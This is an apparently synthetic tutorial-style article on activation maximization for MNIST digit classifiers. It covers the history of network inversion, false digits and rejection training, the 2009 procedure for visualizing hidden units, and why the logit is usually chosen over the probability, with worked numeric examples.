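# Activation maximization on MNIST digit classifiers: how the maximizing image is made and what it shows

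## What a digit classifier computes and what is being maximized

Activation maximization is a technique for examining a trained neural network. An investigator picks one unit of the network, such as the output for the digit "3", and searches for the input that makes this unit respond most strongly. The search changes only the input, not the network. With an image classifier, the result is a picture. Much of the technique's appeal is that people can look at a picture, whereas they can't directly read the hundred thousand parameters in even a small network.

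Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and tried it on handwritten digits. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune note that it is also called "feature visualization" and compare it to an older neuroscience experiment. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a range of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one image after another, but with an artificial network the investigator can calculate which change to the image would raise the response.

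Digits are convenient for studying activation maximization because anyone can judge whether an image looks like a 3, and digit classifiers can be small enough to write out in full.

### The MNIST images

MNIST, the standard collection of digit images, is drawn from scans held by the US standards institute NIST. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with a label from 0 to 9. A pixel value of 0 is blank background and 255 is full ink. Half of the digits came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students.

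The NIST scans were pure black and white. MNIST's creators shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, which produced grey pixels, and then centred it by its centre of mass in a 28 by 28 image. At least 384 of the 784 pixels are therefore blank in every image, and the training images have hardly any ink near the edges.

*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed this preparation, whose exact steps had been lost, and found a rounding error that puts the average centre of mass half a pixel away from the true centre. Training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test images, so a digit classifier's accuracy can depend on properties of the data that people do not notice. The paper also recovered 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had never distributed. A convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the image)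 misclassified 0.82% of the standard test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The low error rates reported on MNIST therefore slightly understate the error on new digits, but that error is still low.

### From 784 pixels to ten probabilities

The beginners' tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, trains about the simplest network worth examining. The network has 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and ten outputs, with 101,770 adjustable numbers.

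The program first divides every pixel value by 255, so that an image becomes a list of 784 numbers $x_1, \dots, x_{784}$ between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit $j$ then forms a weighted sum of all the pixels and adds a constant, its bias:

$$a_j = \sum_{i=1}^{784} W_{ji}\, x_i + b_j.$$

A positive weight $W_{ji}$ means that ink at pixel $i$ raises the sum, and a negative weight means that ink there lowers it. The unit passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. This rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

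$$h_j = \max(0, a_j).$$

Without a nonlinear function between the layers, the two rounds of weighted sums would collapse into one, and the hidden layer would add nothing. LeCun and colleagues list an error rate of 12% for a classifier with no hidden layer, compared with 1.6% for a network with 800 hidden units.

A second round of weighted sums turns the 128 hidden values into ten raw scores, one per digit:

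$$z_k = \sum_{j=1}^{128} V_{kj}\, h_j + c_k, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 9.$$

These scores are the logits. They can be negative, they can be large, and they do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{m=0}^{9} \exp(z_m)}.$$

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through an example with three classes and logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials of these logits are about 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to roughly 13.09. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit is always the most probable.

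The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 2 to all three logits raises the middle one from 2.2 to 4.2 but leaves its probability at 0.69. Subtracting 2 from only the other two leaves the middle logit at 2.2 but raises its probability to 0.94. An image can therefore score higher on one measure without scoring higher on the other, so anyone who wants to maximize "the response for 3" has to choose between the logit and the probability.

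In the TensorFlow tutorial, the first training image is a 5. Before training, when the weights are random, the network's ten logits for this image lie between −0.63 and 0.68, and the probabilities lie between 0.04 and 0.16. By chance, the correct class has the lowest probability. After five passes through the training set, the network classifies 97.8% of the test images correctly and usually assigns a high probability to its answer. It assigns a probability of 0.99995 to "7" for the first test image and 0.994 to "4" for the fifth. Nearly all of the remaining probability for the fifth image goes to "9", which has much the same strokes as "4".

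### One backward pass, two kinds of gradient

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for one image is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label $y$. The loss is near zero when that probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Its slope with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. For the untrained network and its image of a 5, the slope for the "5" logit is 0.044 − 1 = −0.956, so raising that logit lowers the loss.

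The weights sit further back, and backpropagation is the procedure that carries slopes back to them, layer by layer, with the chain rule of calculus. The same procedure works for any quantity that the network computes. Take a single logit $z_k$, and write $\delta_j$ for its slope with respect to $a_j$, the sum that enters hidden unit $j$. The ReLU acts as a switch here. If $a_j$ is positive, then $\delta_j = V_{kj}$, and if it is negative, a small change in $a_j$ does nothing and $\delta_j = 0$. One more step gives

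$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial W_{ji}} = \delta_j\, x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{128} \delta_j\, W_{ji}.$$

The left-hand formula gives the effect of a small change in a weight, and the right-hand one gives the effect of a small change in a pixel. There are 784 pixel derivatives, one for each pixel, so they form an image that shows where more ink would raise the score and where it would lower it. Both formulas use the same $\delta_j$, so the pixel gradient takes almost no extra computation. Erhan and colleagues wrote out the equivalent for hidden units with a smooth S-shaped response instead of the ReLU, where the on-off switch becomes a factor that shrinks towards zero as the unit saturates.

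If a pixel is 0 in every training image, the left-hand expression is always zero for the weights attached to it, so training leaves them at their random starting values unless a separate penalty shrinks them. The right-hand expression still includes those weights. This is one small reason to expect a search over pixels to put marks where no digit has any, and maximizing images do often look like noise.

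Activation maximization changes the image while holding the network's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights while holding the images fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes its version of the method this way, for a much larger network trained on photographs, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same description.

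### The problem and what it leaves open

In symbols, the maximizing image for digit $k$ is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; z_k(x),$$

where $z_k(x)$ is the logit that the fixed network computes for image $x$, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of images among which the search may choose. The "arg" means that the answer is the image itself, and not the score it reaches. Before the formula picks out a picture, someone has to settle the target, the allowed set and the search method.

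The target can be the logit $z_k$, the softmax probability $p_k$ or the logarithm of that probability. It can also be a hidden unit, for which Erhan and colleagues maximize the input sum $a_j$. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit to the probability because, as in the three-class example, a search can raise the probability of a class just by lowering the logits of the other classes. They also tried the probability and got less striking pictures. Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximizing a logit does not restrain the other logits, so in a network trained on photographs, an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the output for "impala" as well. The same is probably true of 4 and 9 in a digit classifier.

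They also doubt that the rival logits are to blame for the poor results with the probability. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k \left( \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_{m} p_m \frac{\partial z_m}{\partial x} \right),$$

and the factor $p_k$ in front makes the whole expression tiny whenever the starting image has a low probability for the class, so the search barely moves. The logarithm of the probability has the same gradient without that factor. It still takes the rivals into account, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it behaves well.

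The maximization usually has no solution unless the set of allowed images is restricted. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and along many directions the logit rises without limit as the pixel values grow. Erhan and colleagues required the image's norm, the square root of the summed squared pixels, to equal a fixed number $\rho$. For digits, the obvious alternative is to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Simonyan and colleagues set no hard limit and instead subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared norm to discourage large pixel values.

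The maximizing image always depends on both the network and the set of allowed images. This is easiest to see in a classifier with no hidden layer, where the logit is just $w \cdot x$ plus a constant. Under a norm constraint, the best image is the weight vector rescaled to length $\rho$, negative values included, which looks soft and grey. Under pixel bounds, the best image has full ink wherever the weight is positive and none wherever it is negative, however small the weight, so it is black and white with no greys. Both are correct maximizing images for the same weights.

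A network with a hidden layer generally has no such shortcut, and the image found can depend on how the search is done. For example, suppose an imaginary network has two pixels, two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and a single logit $z = 2h_1 + 3h_2$. At the image (0.6, 0.2), only the first hidden unit is active and the logit is 0.8. The pixel gradient is (2, −2), so adding ink to the first pixel and removing it from the second raises the logit. A step of one tenth of the gradient leads to (0.8, 0.0), with a logit of 1.6. Another step, clipped to keep the pixels between 0 and 1, leads to (1, 0), with a logit of 2. No small permitted change raises the logit further, but the image (0, 1) has a logit of 3, and a search that started at (0.2, 0.6) would have found it.

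This is gradient ascent, and (1, 0) is a local maximum, which means it scores higher than all neighbouring images but may not be the best image overall. Real digit networks take 784 pixels instead of two, and neither gradient ascent nor gradient-free search is generally guaranteed to find the true $x^*$. In practice, "maximizing image" means whatever image the search returned.

### Three methods that are easily confused with it

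The simplest way to find an image that a unit responds to is to run the whole test set through the network and keep the highest-scoring image. This search can only return a handwritten digit from the test set, whereas activation maximization can return any image in the allowed set. Erhan and colleagues started with the simpler method but gave it up because it left unclear how many top images to keep, what those images had in common, and which of their pixels produced the response.

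A heatmap explains one prediction by marking the pixels in a given image, such as a particular handwritten 3, that mattered to the score. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) reserve the word "explanation" for this and use "interpretation" for turning a whole class into something a person can look at, such as a maximizing image. Both methods can use the pixel gradient. One common heatmap shows the size of that gradient at the given image, which is computed once, without a search.

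An adversarial example is a real image changed slightly so that the network assigns it to a different class, though a person sees no reason for the switch. The gradient steps used in activation maximization can also produce adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues describe a photograph of a school bus that a classifier labels "ostrich" after a small alteration. Activation maximization usually starts from random or blank pixels instead, and nothing in the formula keeps the result close to a real digit.

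## 1986 to 1993: the first searches for inputs that produce a chosen output

The idea behind activation maximization first appeared as "network inversion", which means choosing an output and looking for an input that makes a trained network produce it. Linden (1992) gave a short history of the method in *Re: Network Inversion*, a reply to a question on an internet newsgroup. The earliest publication he had found was a 1986 paper by Ronald Williams. Linden and his colleague J. Kindermann, at the German research centre GMD, independently reached the same method in 1988 and 1989 and tried it on handwritten digits. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) give the same order of events in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*.

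### Running a network backwards

Backpropagation was new in 1986, and its purpose was to find weights. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that a network relates an input, a set of weights and an output, and that any two of these can be used to solve for the third. A forward pass computes the output, training finds the weights, and extending the backward pass to the input units finds an input for a given output.

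Williams's test used spelling rather than pictures. He built a small imitation of NETtalk, Sejnowski and Rosenberg's network for converting written text into speech sounds. His version covered only seven words: can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. Linden's history incorrectly describes him as training on the NETtalk database itself. After training the network, Williams froze the weights, set the unknown letter units to about 0.1, chose a target sound and adjusted the letter units to produce it, typically for 50 steps at a rate of 0.1. In each position he took the letter with the highest value as the answer. When he presented the sounds of "was" one at a time, the search first favoured "wos", then corrected the vowel once he presented the final consonant. It settled on the right vowel in every such trial.

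Williams called these inversion problems quite simple. He noted that they are under-determined, meaning that several inputs can fit the same output. He suggested looking for an input that satisfies several requirements at once, or for the one nearest to a given starting point.

### The squared-error objective

Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for any continuous multilayer network. With a digit classifier, the investigator writes down a target for each of the ten outputs, for example 1 for "8" and 0 for everything else. The search then reduces the squared error between the targets $t_k$ and the outputs $o_k(x)$:

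$$E(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \bigl(t_k - o_k(x)\bigr)^2.$$

*The Algorithm* (1995), a page from the manual of the neural network simulator SNNS, sets out the procedure:

1. Fill the input with a uniform starting pattern.
2. Run the network forward and compare its outputs with the targets.
3. Propagate the error back to the input without changing any weights. This gives $\partial E / \partial x$.
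4. Replace $x$ with $x - \eta\, \partial E / \partial x$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and go back to step 2. Stop when the outputs are within a set distance of the targets.

Digit networks of the time usually had sigmoid outputs, $o_k = 1/(1 + e^{-z_k})$, which squeeze each logit separately into the range from 0 to 1. For such a network the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} (t_k - o_k)\, o_k (1 - o_k)\, \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}.$$

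Maximizing the logit for "8" uses only the gradient $\partial z_8 / \partial x$. Inversion uses the gradients of all ten logits, and the factor $(t_k - o_k)$ shrinks each one's influence as its output nears the target. The search therefore slows down and stops, whereas a logit can keep rising for as long as the allowed set of images permits. If the output for "8" starts close to 0, the factor $o_k(1 - o_k)$ is also small and the search barely changes the image, as happens when maximizing the softmax probability.

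If a single sigmoid output depends on two pixels through the logit $z = 4x_1 + 4x_2 - 4$, it equals a target of 0.9 wherever the pixels add up to about 1.55. Each gradient step changes both pixels by the same amount, so a search from (0, 0) ends near (0.77, 0.77) and one from (0.4, 0) ends near (0.97, 0.57). Both endpoints produce the target output exactly. If the searches instead maximize the output, with the pixels kept between 0 and 1, both end at (1, 1), where the output is 0.98.

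Inversion with a target of exactly 1 is close to maximization that stops early. A sigmoid output never reaches 1, so the error never reaches zero, and without a stopping rule the search would keep raising the logit for "8" and lowering the others. Erhan and colleagues dropped the target in 2009.

The plain update can also push pixels outside their valid range. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks with Respect to the Detection of Spurious Patterns*, Vasconcelos (1995) avoided this by writing each pixel as a sigmoid of a hidden variable, $x_i = 1/(1 + e^{-u_i})$, and searching over the $u_i$. The sigmoid keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

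### Many images for one target

Linden and Kindermann state that the answer is not unique and depends on where the search starts. Lu and colleagues add that, in general, infinitely many inputs produce a given output. They call the results of the iterative method "random inversions" because the investigator usually picks the starting point at random and has little other control over which input the search finds.

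One of Vasconcelos's digit networks had 384 pixels and 80 hidden units. The hidden units receive only 80 weighted sums, so the image can change in at least 304 independent directions without altering any of those sums, and therefore without altering any output. The pixel bounds limit how far the image can move, but two quite different images can still produce the same outputs. Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, used this kind of freedom deliberately. He calculated an inverse directly and then added whichever of these "null space" changes suited the application. Linden doubted that a direct calculation was possible, since many inputs can share an output, and he objected that Rossen's method left out the thresholds (the biases).

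Adding a preference to the search also narrows the choice. Kindermann and Linden (1989), in *Detection of Minimal Microfeatures by Internal Feedback*, combined the error signal with "input decay". This presumably works like weight decay in training, shrinking every input value a little at each step so that ink remains only where it helps produce the target output. Linden and Kindermann also used an objective that penalized moving away from a given input.

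Lu and colleagues reject this extended objective. If the penalty is strong, the search stays at the given input, which usually does not produce the target output. If it is weak, the search may still miss the target. In their test on a network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output, the search had not converged after 10,000 steps, even with a small penalty. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to reach an exact output, but it matters much less if the aim is an image of what raises the score for "8", because there is no exact score to reach. Simonyan and colleagues later penalized the input's squared norm, which similarly pulls the search towards an input of all zeros.

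### False digits

In the early 1990s, the practical concern was how a digit recognizer would handle an input that is not a digit. Smieja and Mühlenbein illustrated this in 1992 with their "dog-paw test", retold by Vasconcelos, in which a dog puts its paw on the drawing board of an unattended digit recognizer. The recognizer should reject the print, but ordinary training does not ensure that it will.

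Vasconcelos credits Linden and Kindermann with one of the first detailed studies of the problem, which found that a multilayer network can assign completely random patterns to a class with high confidence. Vasconcelos repeated the inversions on postcode characters from British mail, with separate networks for machine-printed and handwritten digits. He started from random patterns of "on" and "off" pixels and searched until the network classified the result as his chosen digit. These "false digits" were badly deformed for both kinds of network.

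He suspected that the blank pixels caused the noise, because their zeros leave the attached weights untrained. He tried pixel values from −1 to 1 instead, so that blank pixels would count in training, but the false digits looked no better. He compared only ten images of each kind by eye, but the result suggests that untrained weights at blank pixels are not the main reason for the noise.

He also measured how similar each false digit was to the average training image of its class by multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding up the products. For machine-printed digits the result averaged 47, compared with 222 when he multiplied each class average by itself. For handwritten digits it averaged 31, compared with about 141. The false handwritten "1" scored 0.82, compared with 97 for the average "1" multiplied by itself, so the network could classify an image as a "1" even when it had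 almost nothing in common with the average "1".

In Vasconcelos's explanation, a sigmoid unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it divides the space of images with a flat boundary, and its output stays high however far an image lies beyond that boundary. Training puts these boundaries between the classes, where mistakes occur, but doesn't close them around the classes because it includes no examples from outside them. He demonstrated this by training a network on two clusters of points in a plane and testing it on a grid covering the whole area. Even when he required high confidence, the network rejected only points between the clusters. It confidently classified points at the far edges, which were the least like the training data. He found the same pattern with nine clusters.

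The drawings show a plane with a few clusters, which is much simpler than a space of 384 pixels, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it. A 1991 study by Lee, which Vasconcelos cites, supports the explanation. It compared classifiers on handwritten characters and found that nearest-neighbour classifiers and radial basis function networks, which judge an input by its distance from stored examples or centres, readily rejected random shapes that a multilayer network accepted. In *Efficient detection of spurious inputs for improving the robustness of MLP networks*, Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset (1995) proposed changing the units themselves, for instance by replacing the sigmoid with a bell-shaped Gaussian, which responds only to a limited range of sums.

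### Training on rubbish

Linden and Kindermann had proposed a simpler remedy, which Vasconcelos calls negative training. The trainer adds meaningless patterns to the training set and teaches the network to reject them, either with an extra "reject" output or by making all ten digit outputs low. Bromley and Denker (1993) applied the same method in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, and later work used a similar method when it retrained networks on fooling images.

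Vasconcelos tested how much the method helps. He trained networks with 384 inputs, 80 hidden units and ten outputs on 1,000 handwritten digits, some with random black-and-white patterns added as rubbish and some without. He then tested them on 2,000 other digits and on 7,800 handwritten letters, which the networks should reject. A network rejected an image unless its highest output exceeded every other output by a required margin.

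| Required margin | Standard: digits correct (%) | Standard: letters rejected (%) | With rubbish: digits correct (%) | With rubbish: letters rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 0 | 91.5 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 89.4 | 17 | 87.2 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 88.2 | 25 | 86.2 | 36 |
| 0.35 | 84.4 | 32 | 80.3 | 48 |
| 0.45 | 80.8 | 46 | 79.4 | 56 |
| 0.55 | 81.3 | 48 | 80.2 | 53 |
| 0.65 | 72.9 | 64 | 78.4 | 60 |

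At most margins, the network trained with rubbish rejects 5 to 16 percentage points more letters than the standard network, but it also classifies fewer digits correctly. A stricter margin on the standard network would give part of the same gain. At a margin of 0.15, the network trained with rubbish classifies 87.2% of digits correctly and rejects 28% of letters, while the standard network at 0.25 classifies 88.2% correctly and rejects 25%. Training with rubbish does seem to help at 0.65, where the network rejects nearly as many letters as the standard one and classifies 5.5 percentage points more digits correctly.

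The figures are also noisy. The standard network's score goes up as the margin rises from 0.45 to 0.55, but a stricter margin cannot raise the number of digits that one fixed network gets right, so the rows probably come from separate training runs. Letters are also a harsh test, because a person without context could easily read an O as "0" or a Z as "2". With a margin of 0.25, a standard network accepted 288 of the 300 O's and 261 of the 300 Z's as those digits.

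Inversion tests the remedy more directly because it searches for inputs that the network still accepts. When Vasconcelos inverted a network he had trained on machine-printed digits and rubbish, the images looked somewhat better but were still too indistinct to read as numerals. Negative training did close the boundaries in his two-dimensional example, where he had placed the negative points all around the clusters by hand. Random patterns don't cover 384 dimensions that thoroughly, so a search can end up in the gaps.

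His alternative was to attach a "guard unit" to each class, which stores the average training image of that class and rejects any input too different from it. In a smaller experiment, with 20 hidden units and 400 training digits, he compared guarded and standard networks at settings where they classified 77% of digits correctly. The guarded network rejected 55% of letters, compared with 37% for the standard one.

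Inverting the guarded networks also gave images that looked much more like digits, and their average similarity to the machine-printed class averages rose from 47 to 142. The guard units guaranteed a high similarity because they accept only images above a set similarity to the class average, and the digit-like shapes came from those stored averages. Vasconcelos took the results as a sign that the guarded network tolerates less distortion. This is true of the combined system, but the multilayer network inside it had the same kind of open boundaries as before.

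## 2009 to 2015: the standard procedure, step by step

The early inversion experiments started from a network's output units, whose meanings are known from the labels. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues wanted to know what the hidden units respond to. Researchers had recently found ways to train networks with several hidden layers, but they could easily picture only the first. A first-layer unit has one weight for each pixel, so its weights form an image, which for digits often looks like a pen-stroke detector. A unit in the second or third layer has weights for other units rather than pixels, so Erhan and colleagues searched for the input that excites it most and displayed that instead.

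### The 2009 experiment

The experiment used two types of network with three hidden layers. In a deep belief network, each layer learns a probability model of the layer below, and the trained network can run in reverse to generate images. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to restore its input after random damage, such as pixels switched to black or white. Neither type needs labels for this stage of training. The digit networks learned from 2.5 million images that a program made by bending and stretching MNIST digits. Other networks learned from 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

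All of the paper's digit pictures show hidden units after this unlabelled training. The networks had no output for "3" at that stage, so the pictures cannot show what a classifier responds to in a 3. Labels affected the pictures only indirectly, because Erhan and colleagues chose settings such as the number of hidden units by checking how well each network classified digits after further, supervised training. They made the pictures before that step because they also wanted to generate images from the deep belief network, which is impossible after supervised training. In their conclusion, they report that the method behaves similarly after supervised training, with searches that converge and more complicated features in higher layers, but they give no pictures or numbers for this.

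For each hidden unit in the second or third layer, they followed these steps:

1. Draw each of the 784 pixels independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation, meaning the sum that enters the unit, with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the image a step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
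5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly increases.

They did this from nine random starts and kept the image with the highest activation. The same step size worked for every unit in a layer.

Most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern and reached similar activations. This surprised Erhan and colleagues, because the response of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many local maxima. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these functions tend to have a single peak. Nine starts would miss a second pattern that attracts a third of all starts only 2.6% of the time, but they would miss one that attracts a tenth 39% of the time, so they are weak evidence against a rarer pattern.

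A second test checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit. Erhan and colleagues fed every unit's best image to the network and recorded how strongly the other units responded. After they corrected for units that respond to almost anything, each image mostly excited the unit it came from, so the search had not simply found noise that excites every unit.

The patterns from the third layer were more complex than those from lower layers, and Erhan and colleagues thought some looked like "pseudo-digits". They also tried keeping all pixels between 0 and 1, but the pictures got worse. They accepted negative pixel values because they wanted images comparable to first-layer filters, which also have negative values.

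On larger natural image patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led the search to a single optimum. These patches have 400 pixels, about half as many as an MNIST image, so the number of pixels can't be the whole reason. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the larger patches vary in more complicated ways, and that the method had worked on MNIST because digits are relatively simple to model.

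### Two other ways to picture a hidden unit

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximization with two alternatives on the second layer of the deep belief network. In the first, the program fixes the chosen unit at 1 and repeatedly resamples the other units in the top two layers, each layer given the other. Every 100 rounds, it passes the result down to the pixels to produce an image. The investigator can look at the images separately or average them.

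For digits, these samples looked like training examples, with one or two kinds of digit per unit, and the average looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other. Activation maximization gave images that looked more like parts of digits. Bayes' rule helps to explain the difference. For a hidden unit $h$ and an image $x$,

$$p(h = 1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h = 1)\, p(h = 1)}{p(x)}.$$

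Sampling draws images in proportion to $p(x \mid h = 1)$, so images that are common when the unit is on appear more often. Activation maximization at least approximately maximizes $p(h = 1 \mid x)$, which is proportional to $p(x \mid h = 1)$ divided by $p(x)$, the overall probability of the image.

Suppose the unit is on a tenth of the time. Image A has a probability of 0.01 when the unit is on and 0.005 overall, while image B has a probability of 0.0001 when the unit is on and 0.00002 overall. The sampler returns A a hundred times as often as B. But the unit has a 20% chance of being on for A and a 50% chance for B, so activation maximization ranks B higher, and it can select an image that hardly ever occurs. Erhan and colleagues show that the two methods agree if the images that go with the unit cluster tightly enough around one image, compared with images in general. They add that fragments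 may describe a single unit more accurately, since many other units help shape a complete sampled digit.

The second alternative, which Lee, Ekanadham and Ng introduced in 2008, sums the first-layer filters, weighting each by its connection to the chosen second-layer unit. It needs no search, but someone has to decide how many filters to include. Erhan and colleagues chose 100 by eye. The method also ignores the first layer's nonlinear response.

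The weighted sum is closely related to a single step of gradient ascent. If the first-layer units have sigmoid responses $s_j$ and weights $W_{ji}$, and $v_j$ is the connection from unit $j$ to the chosen unit, then the gradient with respect to pixel $i$ is

$$\sum_j v_j\, s_j (1 - s_j)\, W_{ji}.$$

When all first-layer units are about equally sensitive, the factors $s_j(1 - s_j)$ are about equal, and the gradient points in nearly the same direction as the weighted sum of filters. In a network without biases, the directions match exactly at a blank image, where every factor is 0.25. As the image changes, some units saturate and the factors become unequal. Gradient ascent recomputes the factors at every step, whereas the weighted sum omits them.

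In the comparison, the weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of the features that activation maximization found, and the maximizing images were sharper. Erhan and colleagues judged this by eye, without an objective measure. Activation maximization requires only a gradient, so it works on an ordinary digit classifier, whereas sampling, the third method, requires a network that can generate images.

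### The recipe for a digit's logit

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier trained with labels, which removes one difficulty. When a network learns without labels, someone has to run labelled images through it to discover which unit, if any, responds to a particular class. A classifier has one output for each class, so the investigator already knows which unit to maximize. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, but the procedure carries over to a digit classifier:

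1. Train the network and freeze its weights and biases. Choose a digit $k$ and take the logit $z_k$, before the softmax, as the target.
2. Choose a starting image $x$, for example uniform noise or a blank image with a little noise.
3. Optionally, shift, rotate or rescale a copy of the image by a small random amount.
4. Run the image (or the altered copy) forward through the network to get $z_k$.
5. Propagate backwards to get the gradient $g = \partial z_k / \partial x$, going back through the shift or rotation if there was one.
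6. Replace $x$ with $x + \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
7. Apply the limits: rescale $x$ to the chosen norm or clip its pixels to the range 0 to 1. Apply any regularizer, such as a slight blur.
8. Return to step 3 until $z_k$ hardly rises or the number of steps reaches a set maximum.
9. Repeat from other starting images. Keep the one with the highest logit, or show them all.

Step 2 depends on how the network received its training images. Simonyan and colleagues had subtracted the average training image from every photograph, so they started the search from an input of all zeros and added the average back at the end. For a digit network trained this way, an input of zeros represents the average training image, a grey smudge in the middle. If pixel values are only scaled to between 0 and 1, as in the TensorFlow tutorial, zeros represent a blank image. A penalty on the norm therefore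 pulls the search towards the smudge in the first case and the blank image in the second.

Published code for MNIST follows the same outline. *Attention on MNIST (Saliency and grad-CAM)*, a programming notebook, trains a digit classifier to 99% test accuracy and replaces its softmax with a linear output before visualizing it. *Exercise 12.2*, which applies activation maximization to a convolutional digit network, uses 50 updates with a step size of 1. It first divides each gradient by its norm, so every update moves the image the same distance, however steep the logit is at that point.

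### Why a logit and not a probability

Maximizing the probability $p_k$ is the same problem as maximizing its logarithm, since the logarithm preserves order, but the gradients behave differently. From the definition of softmax,

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_{j=0}^{9} \exp(z_j).$$

Differentiating the second term gives each logit's gradient multiplied by $\exp(z_j)$ and divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is just $p_j$. Therefore

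$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_{j=0}^{9} p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x} = \sum_{j \neq k} p_j \left( \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x} \right).$$

The last step holds because the ten probabilities add up to 1. It shows that the search compares digit $k$ with each rival and weights each comparison by that rival's probability.

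These weights add up to $1 - p_k$, so the gradient shrinks as the network becomes certain. The TensorFlow network gives its first test image a probability of 0.99995 for "7". At that image, the gradient of the log-probability is at most 0.00005 times the largest difference between the logit gradients. The search has practically stopped, although the logit for "7" could still rise a long way. This need not be a problem for an investigator who wants an image that the network confidently calls a 7, because they already have one and further steps would only exaggerate it.

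The gradient of the probability $p_k$ is the gradient of $\log p_k$ multiplied by $p_k$, so it is small when $p_k$ is near 0 or 1. With two classes, it equals the difference between the logit gradients multiplied by $p_k(1 - p_k)$, a factor that is 0.25 when $p_k$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p_k$ is 0.001 or 0.999. Dividing each gradient by its norm, as in *Exercise 12.2*, removes this problem and makes the gradients of $p_k$ and $\log p_k$ identical, because they differ only in length.

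The log-probability of a digit still depends on the logits of its rivals. Suppose "3" and "8" each have a probability of one half, and ink at some pixel lowers the logit for "3" by 1 per unit and the logit for "8" by 4 per unit. The derivative of the log-probability of "3" is then $0.5 \times (-1 + 4) = 1.5$. Maximizing the log-probability therefore adds ink at this pixel, even though the ink is evidence against a 3, because it is stronger evidence against an 8. Maximizing the logit removes the ink. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses logits for this reason, as Simonyan and colleagues did.

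The choice between logit and log-probability also affects which strokes appear. When "9" is the only serious rival, the log-probability of "4" depends on the difference between their logits, so ink that raises both equally has no effect on it. Strokes that a 4 and a 9 share will therefore tend to be faint or missing, and the search will concentrate on what separates the two, such as the gap at the top of the 4. Maximizing the logit also favors the shared strokes. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, describes a logit as the evidence for a class and a probability as the likelihood of the class given the evidence. The logit seems the more natural target for a picture of a typical 4, though softmax hides an ambiguity in the logits that makes this less clear-cut. The log-probability is better for showing what makes the network choose 4 over 9.

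### Four pixels and no hidden layer

A classifier with four input pixels and no hidden layer is small enough to solve by hand. Let the logit be $z = w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5, -3)$. The gradient is $w$ at every image, so the steps never get smaller. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds $0.1 \times \lVert w \rVert^2 = 1.425$ to the logit. Starting from a blank image (all zeros), 100 steps produce the image (20, −10, 5, −30), with a logit of 142.5, and another 100 steps double both.

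Now fix the norm at 1. The best image is

$$\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} = (0.53, -0.26, 0.13, -0.79), \qquad z = \lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{14.25} \approx 3.77.$$

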